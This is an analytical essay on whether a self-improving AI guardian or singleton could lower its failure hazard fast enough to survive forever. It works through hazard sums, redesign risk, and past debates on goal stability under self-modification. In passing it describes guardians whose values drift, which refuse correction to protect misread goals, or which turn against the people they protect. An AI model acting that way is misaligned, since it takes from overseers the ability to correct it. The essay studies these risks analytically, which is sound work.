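# Whether a self-improving guardian can make its failure rate fall fast enough to survive forever

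## What it would mean for a guardian to last forever

A guardian is a system whose lasting task is to protect a civilization from catastrophe, including any it might cause itself. Writers on the long-term future usually imagine an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans, though a world government could also be a guardian. The idea comes from the study of existential risk, the risk of disasters that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A machine that never stops watching looks like an obvious safeguard because new technologies keep adding ways to wreck a civilization and human institutions react slowly.

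A guardian can fail too. If it only has to last a few decades, ordinary good engineering may be enough. If it has to last forever, it faces an unlimited number of occasions to fail, and if the chance of failure on each occasion stays the same, however small, it is certain to fail eventually. So the chance has to keep shrinking. A guardian that improves itself seems well suited to this, because each version could be more capable and more careful than the last. But each new version also changes the one thing that everybody depends on, and that change could go wrong.

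### The proposals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described a self-modifying AI that becomes the underlying operating system of the Solar System, and later of all human space. He called this the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network. People could live much as they pleased, and the AI would step in only to stop acts such as aiming a laser at a neighbour's house or creating a mind in order to abuse it.

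Yudkowsky argued for a single system because many separate ones would create repeated chances of disaster. If every AI that passed the human level ran its own territory, most might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor, and everybody not already behind impregnable defences would be lost. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. Putting one Sysop in charge of everything would prevent further chances of this kind.

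That argument is about many AIs side by side, but it applies just as well to one AI over time. If every century of operation, or every rewrite of the Sysop's own code, is another chance to fail, then putting a single system in charge has not removed the risk of failure.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines the general category, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life.

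Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", because surveillance and other security technologies could let it suppress every internal challenge. This argument addresses rebellion but not the singleton's own mistakes, and Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. Today, a badly run state loses ground to its competitors, its people leave, or its reformers copy a better-run neighbour. None of this would help inside a bad singleton, although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself as a precaution.

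In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a more modest design, a machine roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out how to handle the Singularity, the expected upheaval when machine intelligence far outgrows our own. The nanny would be strongly inhibited from modifying its goals and from rapidly modifying its intelligence, and it would be required to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel chose these limits because he thought nobody had any idea how to build what Yudkowsky wanted, an AI that stays benevolent through unlimited self-modification.

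Goertzel's 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that delays the Singularity forever. But freezing the design may not make the job much easier. According to the online reference entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that a fully benevolent self-improving AI poses.

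### What counts as fatal failure

A fatal failure is a failure of the guardian that nobody can undo and that ends the process. A guardian that crashes for a week and restarts has not failed fatally, unless the catastrophe it was meant to stop happens during that week.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence, said that people whose accounts are hacked can get a new password and credit card, but that existential risks allow only one chance. In a later interview for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however advanced the AI gets and whoever attacks it. He did not believe that complex software could be that reliable, and he concluded that nobody should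 ever build general superintelligence.

Survival doesn't require that a guardian never make an error, which Yampolskiy is surely right to call an unusual thing to ask of software. The guardian can make any number of errors that it or its makers manage to repair, as long as it never makes an unrecoverable one.

A guardian fails most plainly when an enemy, an accident or a natural disaster destroys it and leaves nobody able to replace it. It can also keep running but lose its purpose. Goertzel considered this objection to his AI nanny. Because people cannot specify its goals precisely, it might come to interpret them in a way its makers never intended, and then refuse correction because it was built to protect its goals. He proposed giving it another goal, to stay open-minded about whether it is misinterpreting the others, but conceded that it might misinterpret that goal too.

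Finally, the guardian can become the danger. *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A guardian that turned against the people it protects could cause any of them. The dystopia matters most for judging longevity, because it shows that a guardian can last a long time without succeeding. A perpetually stable singleton fails on the day it goes bad, and its stability then prevents recovery.

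### Hazard and existential security

The hazard is the chance of fatal failure in a period, given survival up to that period. Suppose it is a constant 1% per century. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for a hundred centuries and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. This chance approaches zero as *n* grows, so eventual failure is certain, and the expected wait is 100 centuries. Lowering the hazard to a new fixed level lengthens the wait, but failure remains certain. At 0.01% per century, the expected wait would be 10,000 centuries.

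Ord uses the same arithmetic to infer risk from survival. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he points out that humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, so the risk from nature must be well under 1% per century. At 1%, the odds of surviving that long would have been about one in half a billion. He puts the natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century. A guardian has no comparable record, and if it keeps redesigning itself, it may never acquire one, because the version running will always be recent.

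Ord wants humanity to reach what he calls existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. He asks for a strict limit on the total risk over humanity's entire future, a budget that each generation must use sparingly because it can't be replenished. He does not ask for zero risk, which he considers impossible and possibly harmful to pursue.

His numerical example shows how an endless future can fit inside such a budget. Let the risk be 1% in the first century and let it fall by a tenth in each century after that, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

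(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

so there is about a 90.5% chance of never failing at all. The reason is that the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazards over all periods, comes to only 0.01 ÷ 0.1, or 10%, however many centuries go by. The chance of ever failing can't exceed that sum. The hazard may even tick upwards now and then, provided that it shrinks fast enough in the long run for the endless sum to stay finite.

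About nine-tenths of the 10% total risk falls in the first 22 centuries, and the remaining tenth has to cover all the time after that. After a hundred centuries, the risk of catastrophe must be down to about one in four million per century.

Keeping that up would take more and more effort if each century's risks were separate from the next century's. Ord thinks a constant effort might be enough, because some work pays off in every later period, such as understanding existential risks better, building institutions to manage them, or making civilization more prudent and patient. The number of possible man-made dangers may also be limited, so a civilization that has reached the limits of possible technology would stop creating new ones. Carl Shulman, another writer on existential risk, is more optimistic about the timing. In a passage reproduced in *Duration of the time of perils*, he calls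 it quite likely that the catastrophe rate approaches zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. His reasons include wealth that protects against natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilization against biological threats, and local production that can regrow after a disruption.

These are reasons to hope that the risk will fall, but none of them determines how fast, and Ord's figure of a tenth per century is only an illustration. The reasons also apply only partly to a guardian. Shulman's defences work against outside dangers, whereas a guardian adds dangers of its own. Ord's point about lasting investments fits a self-improving machine rather well, since a flaw it removes once could stay removed forever, but only if no later redesign brings it back. The technological ceiling means an end to new dangers for a civilization, but it may hurt a guardian, because it could end improvements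 and leave whatever hazard the best possible design still has.

Michael Aird, a researcher who has written about Ord's account, added that the risk does not have to fall forever if the future is finite. Suppose some insurmountable limit, such as the death of the last stars, arrives in a trillion years, and humanity gets its risk down to one in 100 trillion per year and keeps it there. The total risk over that period is then about 1%. Reaching that level would still take an enormous reduction, since Aird's figure is ten billion times lower than 1% per century. But if a guardian only has to last until the stars go out, a design that is good enough could in principle stop changing.

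### Standing risk and redesign risk

The hazard, so far a single number, has two parts for a guardian that can alter itself: state risk and step risk. Bostrom seems to have been the first to separate them, according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

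A guardian's state risk is its standing risk, the hazard of running the present design for a period without changing it. Its step risk is its redesign risk, the chance that one particular change causes fatal failure, however long the change takes. Standing risk grows with time and redesign risk with the number of redesigns, so a guardian that rewrites itself every hour takes on far more redesign risk than one that does so once in a thousand years, even if each rewrite is equally safe.

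A guardian that stops changing keeps its standing risk, and it eventually fails if that risk has a fixed floor above zero. It can lower its standing risk by continuing to change, but then it keeps taking redesign risk, which also leads to eventual failure if it has such a floor.

Goertzel's nanny would stop redesigning itself for 200 years. At a standing risk of 1% per century, the total risk over that term is about 2%. The nanny must then give way to a more intelligent AI, which amounts to one very large redesign, and the successor faces the same problem of lasting. An unchanging guardian stays as safe as it was only if its surroundings don't change either, so Goertzel orders his nanny to prevent any technology that would threaten its work. A permanent freeze would therefore require a permanent constraint on new technology, but one premise of his argument is that a permanent or very long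 constraint of this kind is undesirable.

Yudkowsky favored letting the AI change itself, though he recognized the risk. His 2001 design includes a brake that he called controlled ascent. The AI counts its own improvements and, if it reaches 50,000 without a programmer's approval, stops improving and calls for help. In his example, that is about fifty times the number it makes on an ordinary day. At 51,000 it shuts down. He wanted the AI to accept the brake on the grounds that too much self-improvement without outside guidance might make it unfriendly, which is essentially redesign risk. He called the automatic version a makeshift safeguard. He also thought that a sound goal system could justify a temporary halt but probably not a permanent one.

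A brake of this kind spaces out the redesigns and gives people time to inspect them. It does not by itself make later redesigns safer than earlier ones, and they must be safer if the guardian is to last forever. If the guardian stops improving after a finite number of redesigns, it is left with the ongoing risk of its final design. If it never stops, the risk from each redesign must also shrink, fast enough that the total over all redesigns is finite.

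## When an endless series of risks leaves a chance of survival

Ord's schedule is one of many that leave a guardian a chance of surviving forever. To find the others, let hₙ be the hazard in period n. Since each hazard is conditional on survival so far, the chain rule of probability gives (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) as the chance of surviving two periods, and the chance of surviving all of them is

P = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

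The mathematician David Eubanks starts from the same product in *Survival Strategies* (2008), where he asks what it would take for anything to last forever, whether a species, a civilization or the data on a hard drive. He assumes only that people can say what counts as survival and that death is permanent, which is also true of fatal failure. He calls a series of yearly survival chances "survivable" if their product is above zero.

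If no single hazard equals 1, P is positive when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite and zero when it is infinite.

### The proof

If the sum is infinite, the chance of surviving forever is zero. For every number x, 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ, because the line 1 − x touches the curve e⁻ˣ at x = 0 and lies below it everywhere else. Applying this bound to each factor and multiplying shows that the chance of surviving the first N periods is at most e raised to the power −(h₁ + … + h_N). As N grows, the sum grows without limit, so the bound falls to zero, and so does the chance of survival.

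Now suppose the sum is finite. For any two hazards a and b, (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Repeating this step shows that the chance of surviving any run of periods is at least 1 minus the sum of their hazards. Since the whole sum is finite, the hazards after some period add up to less than one half. A guardian that survives through that period has at least an even chance of never failing afterwards. Its chance of surviving that long is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and therefore so is P.

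The two halves of the proof also give a quick estimate of P, which lies between 1 − H and e⁻ᴴ, where H is the cumulative hazard. In Ord's example H was 0.1, so P was between 90% and 90.5%.

The proof does not require failures in different periods to be independent. The same hidden flaw might threaten the guardian in every period, or one narrow escape might make another more likely. Each hazard already reflects such dependence, because it is the chance of failure in a period given that the guardian has survived so far.

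When time runs continuously, the hazard becomes a rate h(t), and the chance S(t) of surviving to time t shrinks at the rate h(t) × S(t). Solving that equation gives S(t) = exp(−∫h dt), with the integral running from 0 to t. This is a standard formula of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, and Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use it to work out how a reward should lose value with delay if it might vanish at any moment. The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner apply it to the survival of civilization. For an endless future, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, obtain

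P = exp(−∫h dt), with the integral running from 0 to infinity,

which is positive exactly when the integral is finite.

The philosopher David Thorstad notes in the discussion under his essay *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* that a constant risk means extinction with probability 1, which is weaker than a logical guarantee. Surviving forever would still be possible, just as a fair coin could land heads forever, but its probability would be zero, so nobody would want a civilization to rely on it.

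### Rising hazards and hazards that fall too slowly

The guardian can have a chance of surviving forever even if the hazard jumps upward infinitely many times. Suppose the hazard is 0.01/n² in most periods n, but 0.01/k² in each period 2ᵏ (periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). In period 1,024 it is one in 10,000, roughly ten thousand times higher than in the periods on either side. The hazards across all periods still sum to less than 0.033, so the guardian has a better than 96% chance of never failing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a gentler version, in which the hazard climbs while a civilization acquires dangerous technologies and then falls as it grows rich enough to pay for safety. The climb can greatly reduce the chance of survival, but it can't by itself reduce it to zero.

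The hazard must approach zero for a guardian to have a chance of surviving forever, but that alone isn't enough. A guardian could have a hazard of 10% per period for 10 periods, then 1% for 100 periods, then 0.1% for 1,000, and so on. The hazard falls tenfold at each new stage, but the stage also lasts ten times as long. The guardian's chance of getting through each stage is between 34% and 37%, and there is no last stage, so it eventually fails with probability 1.

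A hazard that only comes close to zero from time to time also leaves no chance of surviving forever. The biostatisticians Putter and Andersen (2026) give an example in *No cure for cure models*, which criticizes models that estimate what share of patients a treatment has cured for good. Their hazard rises and falls in a wave, almost vanishing at regular intervals. During each lull the survival curve goes flat, as though the remaining patients were immune, but the hazard always rises again and the curve eventually falls to zero.

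### How fast is fast enough

The table compares five schedules that all start with a 10% hazard in the first period. This rate is far too high for a real guardian, but it makes the differences easy to see. In the third schedule, ln is the natural logarithm, and n + 1 replaces n because ln 1 is zero.

| Hazard in period n | Cumulative hazard | Survives 100 periods | Survives a million periods | Survives forever | Years at risk |
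|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (constant) | infinite | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1/n | infinite | 59.0% | 23.5% | 0 | infinite |
| 0.096/((n + 1) ln²(n + 1)) | 0.203 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 81.2% | 1.98 |
| 0.1/n² | 0.164 | 84.4% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 1.62 |
| 0.1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (halves every period) | 0.200 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 1.97 |

A guardian whose risk of failure in period n is 0.1/n will eventually fail, although its chance of surviving a billion periods is still about 12%. Between period N and period 2N there are N hazards, each at least 0.1/(2N), so together they add at least 0.05 to the total, however large N is. For large N, the exact figure is about 0.07. The guardian therefore has about a 7% chance of failing each time its age doubles, and there is no limit to the number of doublings it must survive.

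The schedule with the squared logarithm falls only slightly faster, but fast enough to leave a chance of surviving forever. The chance of failing is about 0.13% between periods 1,000 and 2,000, and about 0.03% between one million and two million. The risk during the kth doubling falls roughly as 1/k², so the risks have a finite sum. Any steadily falling hazard can be tested the same way, by checking whether its risks per doubling of age have a finite sum.

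The boundary therefore lies just beyond 1/n. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) consider hazards that fall as a power of time, k × t^(−α), and find that the total is finite only if α is greater than 1. A hazard of 1/(n ln n) falls slightly faster than 1/n, but its sum is still infinite. The sum grows so slowly that it reaches only about 6.2 after 10¹⁰⁰ periods. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes the sum finite.

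There is no slowest schedule that works. Sandberg and Armstrong prove this for schedules of making backup copies by repeating one step, which delays every later step but multiplies the chance of survival by only one more positive factor. The same method works for hazards. A stronger method starts with any schedule of hazards with a finite total and divides each hazard by the square root of the total hazard from that period onwards. The new hazards become larger and larger multiples of the old ones, but their sum is still at most twice the square root of the original total. So a guardian can always improve a little more slowly and still have a chance of surviving forever, though a smaller one.

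In the same discussion, Thorstad sets a much stricter condition than this, saying that in most models there is a chance of escaping extinction only if the risk keeps falling exponentially or faster. That may be true of the growth models he had in mind, but probability theory doesn't require it. A hazard of 0.1/n² falls far more slowly than any exponential and still leaves an 84% chance of surviving forever.

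The last column of the table uses a measure that Eubanks calls "years at risk". It is the number of years at the first year's hazard that would carry the same total risk as the whole endless schedule. If P₁ is the chance of surviving the first year, the years at risk are

y = ln P / ln P₁

His main example is a guardian-like subject whose chance of surviving year n is p raised to the power bⁿ⁻¹, with b between 0 and 1. Multiplying the yearly chances adds the exponents, 1 + b + b² + …, which sum to 1/(1 − b). If b is 0.6, surviving forever is as likely as surviving 2.5 years at the starting risk. Under Ord's schedule, surviving forever is about as likely as surviving ten centuries with a 1% risk in each.

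By this measure, the squared-logarithm schedule and the halving schedule are almost equally dangerous, at just under two years each. But under the halving schedule, 99.9% of the total hazard falls in the first ten periods, while under the squared-logarithm schedule more than 3% is still left after a million.

Eubanks also sets the chance of surviving year n at exp(−c/n^(1+ε)), where c sets the starting risk and ε is positive, and shows that the chance of surviving forever falls sharply as ε approaches zero. The years at risk are always at least 1/ε. They total 1.64 when ε is 1, 10.6 when ε is 0.1 and 100.6 when ε is 0.01. All three schedules are summable, so each leaves some chance of surviving forever. If the first year's hazard is 10%, those chances are about 84%, 33% and one in 40,000.

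The measure works best when the first year is the most dangerous. If a guardian has a hazard of one in a million in the first year, 1% in the second and none after that, the measure gives about 10,000 years at risk, even though the guardian has a 99% chance of surviving forever.

### Adding standing risk and redesign risk

Let s(t) be a guardian's standing risk at time t, as a rate, and let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the risks of its successive redesigns, each given survival up to that point. Then

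P = exp(−∫s dt) × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg plots the logarithm of the probability of survival against time. Standing risk makes the line slope downwards, and a risky transition makes it drop vertically. There is a chance of surviving forever only if the line's total fall is finite, so the falls from each kind of risk must add up to a finite amount.

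Success against one danger can hide another. Putter and Andersen give a medical example, using data on 1,406 leukemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. In a model that counted only relapses, patients over 30 seemed, if anything, more likely to be cured than younger ones, at 87% against 84%. Putter and Andersen think the older patients were dying of something else before they could relapse. Similarly, a guardian with flawless redesigns still fails if its standing risk never falls below some fixed level.

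Spacing the redesigns out doesn't improve the chance of surviving them. That chance is the product of the factors (1 − r₁), (1 − r₂) and so on, which don't include the redesigns' dates. If there are infinitely many redesigns and their risks have an infinite sum, the product is zero, whether the guardian makes them hourly or a billion years apart.

Suppose the guardian redesigns itself in year 1, year 10, year 100 and so on, and each redesign carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure. The guardian eventually fails with probability 1, because there are infinitely many redesigns and each is as dangerous as the first. This is true even though the average risk per year soon becomes tiny. Spacing out the redesigns can still delay failure for a very long time. Only 13 redesigns happen in the first trillion years, and their combined risk is about one in 77,000.

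Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same result for technological progress. If the future holds a fixed series of dangerous experiments, and the danger of each doesn't depend on how many others are running at the same time, running them sooner doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, and only skipping some would lower it.

A longer wait could still make an individual redesign safer, for example by giving the guardian more time to test it. In the slides for a talk on the same work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) model such effects with a hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time needed to get from one level of technology to another, so the total risk is multiplied by 2 to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, and if ζ is one half, it cuts the risk by about 30%. A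 guardian that tests its redesigns carefully probably has a ζ above 1. Even then, longer waits help it last forever only if they reduce the redesign risks enough to make their sum finite.

Waiting also adds risk, because the guardian spends longer with each imperfect design. Suppose every redesign halves the standing risk, starting from 1% per century. If the guardian redesigns itself once a century, its standing risks add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%. If it doubles the wait each time, keeping the designs for one century, two centuries, four centuries and so on, every design adds another 1% and the total is infinite. This case fits Sandberg's advice that a risky transition should happen early if it lowers the ongoing risk and doesn't become more dangerous by happening early.

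A guardian that redesigns itself more often each year can become more likely to fail even as each redesign gets safer. Suppose it makes one redesign in its first year, at a risk of 1%, and each year after that it makes four times as many redesigns as the year before, each half as risky. The sum of the risks then doubles every year. In the seventh year the guardian makes 4,096 redesigns at a risk of about 0.016% each, which gives it a 47% chance of failing that year. Its chance of surviving all seven years is about 28%. If each year's redesigns were one-fifth as risky as the last year's, the yearly total would fall by a fifth each year, and the risks of all the redesigns it ever made would add up to only 5%.

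The same mismatch can arise when safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast the dangers grow. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the dangers of technology grow as (1 + t)ᵏ while safety measures shrink the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)², so the hazard is (1 + t)ᵏ⁻². With k at 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. With k at 1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but its total is infinite, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. A guardian whose redesigns outpaced the methods for checking them could lose its chance of surviving forever in the same way, even if its hazard never rose.

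### When nobody knows the hazard

In practice, nobody would know a guardian's hazard schedule. Suppose it depends on undiscovered facts, such as whether the design has a certain flaw. Each possible set of facts gives a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of surviving forever is the average of e⁻ᴴ over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Since e⁻ᴴ is positive when H is finite and zero when H is infinite, the guardian has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when there is a positive probability that its cumulative hazard is finite.

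Suppose there is a 20% chance that the guardian can remove its flaws quickly enough to have a cumulative hazard of 0.1, and an 80% chance that it has a constant hazard of 1% per century. Its chance of surviving forever is then 0.2 × 0.905, or about 18%. The models that Putter and Andersen criticize have the same structure, in which some patients are immune and the rest eventually suffer the event.

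Whether the guardian can survive forever depends on the hazard in each century given survival so far. Among the cases in this example in which it has lasted a thousand centuries, the constant 1% applies in only about one in 5,000, so the hazard is tiny by then, and it adds up to a finite total over all centuries. Averaging the hazards using the original weights would be a mistake, because that average never falls below 0.8% per century and so would seem to rule out surviving forever.

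A hazard of this kind can fall too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. Schultheis and colleagues consider a constant hazard of unknown size, with beliefs about it that follow a gamma distribution, a standard bell-like or steadily falling curve over the positive numbers. If the distribution has parameters α and β, the expected hazard, given survival to time t, is α/(β + t), which falls over time, but the chance of surviving to t is 1/(1 + t/β)^α, which still approaches zero.

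With α equal to 1 and β equal to 100 centuries, the expected hazard starts at 1% per century and drops to 0.5% after 100 centuries. The chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is about 1%, compared with roughly one in 10⁴³ for a guardian known to have a constant hazard of 1%. But the expected hazard falls only about as fast as 1/t, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. No guardian in this example gets safer, and the expected hazard falls only because the more dangerous guardians tend to fail first, so the survivors tend to be the safer ones.

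The gamma distribution allows hazards arbitrarily close to zero, but it gives no probability to a hazard of exactly zero, and any constant hazard above zero is eventually fatal. Someone who thinks a guardian has a real chance of lasting forever must therefore think it has a real chance of making its total risk finite, not just keeping the risk low.

### Near-certainty and finite lifetimes

A finite total risk does not guarantee survival. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies the gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed redesign. He requires its false acceptance rates, the chances of accepting an unsafe redesign, to have a finite sum. His introduction correctly says that this gives a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change. But he later says that it makes the system "almost surely safe",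 which in probability theory means safe with probability 1.

A guardian can have a finite cumulative hazard and still be very unlikely to survive. For example, a guardian with a 50% hazard in each of its first 20 periods and none afterwards has a cumulative hazard of 10, but its chance of surviving is about one in a million.

If the risks have a finite sum, a system that can carry on after its failures will almost surely have only finitely many of them. This is reassuring when failures can be repaired, but not when a single failure is fatal. The longer a guardian survives, the better its chance of never failing. On the 0.1/n² schedule, that chance is about 99.9% after a hundred periods without failure. To have such a good chance from the beginning, a guardian would need a cumulative hazard that is small as well as finite, and 0.001 is small enough.

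As Aird's example showed, the series of risks doesn't have to converge if the guardian only needs to last for a limited time. Besides the death of the stars, Sandberg and Armstrong mention another possible limit: matter may eventually become too unstable to store information. With a constant hazard h per period, the chance of failure over N periods is 1 − (1 − h)ᴺ, so the guardian's prospects depend on how small h is compared with 1/N. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the formula to a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk per century of no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). An even chance requires about one in 14 million, and a 99% chance about one in a billion.

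Under a constant hazard, the period a guardian has a 99% chance of surviving is much shorter than the period it has an even chance of surviving. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the constant-hazard model to AI systems that carry out long tasks, measuring a task's length by how long a human would need. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long, and 99% of the time on tasks about one sixty-ninth as long. By the same calculation, a guardian with an even chance of lasting a million years would have a 99% chance of surviving the first 14,500 years or so.

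Over a limited time, a schedule that is certain to fail eventually can give better odds of survival than one that might last forever. A constant hazard of one in a billion per century gives a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, while the halving schedule in the table gives only 81%.

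## Shared flaws and backup copies

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a guardian's method of checking its own redesigns is unsound. Each redesign has a 1% chance of being fatal if the method is unsound and no chance if it is sound. The first redesign then carries a risk of one in 10,000, but the guardian has a 99% chance of surviving a billion redesigns, because they are all safe if the method is sound. If each redesign instead carried an independent risk of one in 10,000, the first would be just as dangerous, but the guardian would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 100,000 redesigns.

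Over time, a guardian does better when its risks have a common source, but a common source makes backup copies less useful. Ten copies that rely on the same unsound method can all fail because of it, so nine of them add no protection against that flaw.

### A billion separate chances

In online discussions between 2011 and 2013, Yudkowsky and several critics argued about how risk builds up as an AI changes itself. Some people would settle for a safety method that seemed 40% likely to work. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI modified itself about a billion times, and the method left a separate chance of warping its goals at each change, the chance of disaster would be close to 100%, not 60%.

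If each change carries a separate one-in-a-billion risk of failure, the chance of surviving a billion changes is about 37%. At one in 100 billion, it is 99%, the figure the researcher Benja Fallenstein gives in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013). That risk is low enough for a billion changes, but not for an endless series.

In his 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky asks only that the total risk have no significant part that is conditionally independent at each self-modification. This allows some risk overall, but no significant new chance of failure at each change that would remain even if the method were sound and every earlier change had gone well. He thought this standard might be achievable because an AI first modifies itself inside a computer chip, where very little happens by chance.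 Mathematical proof was his obvious starting point, because if every redesign comes with a proof from the same axioms, any doubt about the axioms is a single doubt, however many redesigns rest on them.

Proof doesn't remove every separate risk. Fallenstein pointed out that a proof describes an ideal computer, and a cosmic ray can still hit a transistor in a real one. She proposed handling such faults with error correction and probabilistic reasoning.

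Yudkowsky's earlier essay *What I Think, If Not Why* suggests that the danger to an AI's goals might end by itself. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insight to build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does so. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, which then stay fixed. Such an AI risks its goals only a limited number of times, so it might well keep them forever. But those goals could already be wrong when they become fixed, in which case the AI has failed as a guardian.

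### Repairs and falling risks

One critic objected that a bug would not necessarily survive a billion modifications, because the fourth or tenth version might find it, perhaps with human help. A half-finished AI might also keep working despite its flaws and repair itself as it learned more about its purpose.

The reply was that some bugs affect the part of the AI that decides which changes to make. An AI with such a bug might mistake its bugs for sound code and add more of them. Another objection was that repairs might not restore the right goals. An AI may well find out what its makers intended, but knowing this doesn't by itself make the AI want what they wanted.

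A guardian can repair a flaw if it recognises the flaw before it does fatal harm. Even then, repair may only lower the risk. Suppose each redesign has a one-in-1,000 chance of adding a flaw that would eventually be fatal, and later versions catch 90% of these flaws in time. Each redesign still carries a one-in-10,000 risk, so with endless redesigns the guardian eventually fails. To have a chance of lasting forever, it would have to keep catching a larger share of its flaws, with the share rising fast enough that the remaining risks add up to a finite sum.

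Another critic pointed out that risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2% (about 1.1%), so no single step needs to be almost perfectly safe from the beginning. Someone asked how the risks could fall like that if they were statistically independent. Independent events can have any probabilities, so this is possible, but something would have to make the risks fall. The sceptic could imagine it if people or lesser AIs had long intervals in which to solve problems for the machine, but thought neither the help nor the time was likely.

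The critic compared AI to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and now grows much more reliably. The comparison doesn't help much, because a guardian can't recover from a fatal failure the way an economy can recover from a bad decade.

A tenfold drop at every step is also far more than a guardian needs, since risks that fall as 1/n² are enough. If the risk at the nth redesign is 0.006/n², the total is also about 1%, and the billionth redesign must be safe to within six parts in 10²¹. That is extraordinarily demanding, but far less so than the risk of roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ that the critic's series would reach.

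One participant in the debate raised the possibility that a growing machine could spend its extra computing power on making each change safer than the last, but added that something would have to lead the machine to adopt this strategy. It might instead accept a one-in-10-billion risk with every change, to avoid wasting resources on further checks. At that rate, the chance of failure is about 10% over a billion changes, and failure is almost certain over 100 billion.

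### The martingale argument

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that mathematical logic was the right tool for keeping failure rare over so many steps. He suggested using a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. He wanted to balance every possible step towards failure with a possible step away from it, so that the total risk could stay bounded even if every step involved some chance.

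Fallenstein worked out how this could give a guarantee. Let X(t) be a measure of safety between 0 and 1, which is 0 exactly when the system has fatally failed and then stays at 0. Suppose that, given what is known at time t, the expected value of X at any later time u is at least X(t). X(u) is 0 if the system has failed by u and at most 1 if it hasn't, so its expected value can't exceed the probability that the system hasn't failed by u. That probability is therefore at least X(t). This holds however late u is, and failure is permanent, so the probability of never failing is also at least X(t).

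She illustrated this with a civilization whose X is the share of the universe's resources it controls. If it starts with 90% and its share never falls in expectation, it has at least a 90% chance of never losing everything.

The condition forces the risks to shrink. Suppose X starts at 0.9, and each step either destroys the guardian or raises X, first to 0.99, then to 0.999, then to 0.9999, and so on. To keep the expected value level, the chances of failure must be about 9.1%, 0.9%, 0.09% and so on, and the chance of surviving every step is exactly 90%. If the risk were instead a constant 1% per step, X would have to rise by about 1% after each success. It would reach about 0.995 after ten steps, and an eleventh rise would take it past its maximum of 1.

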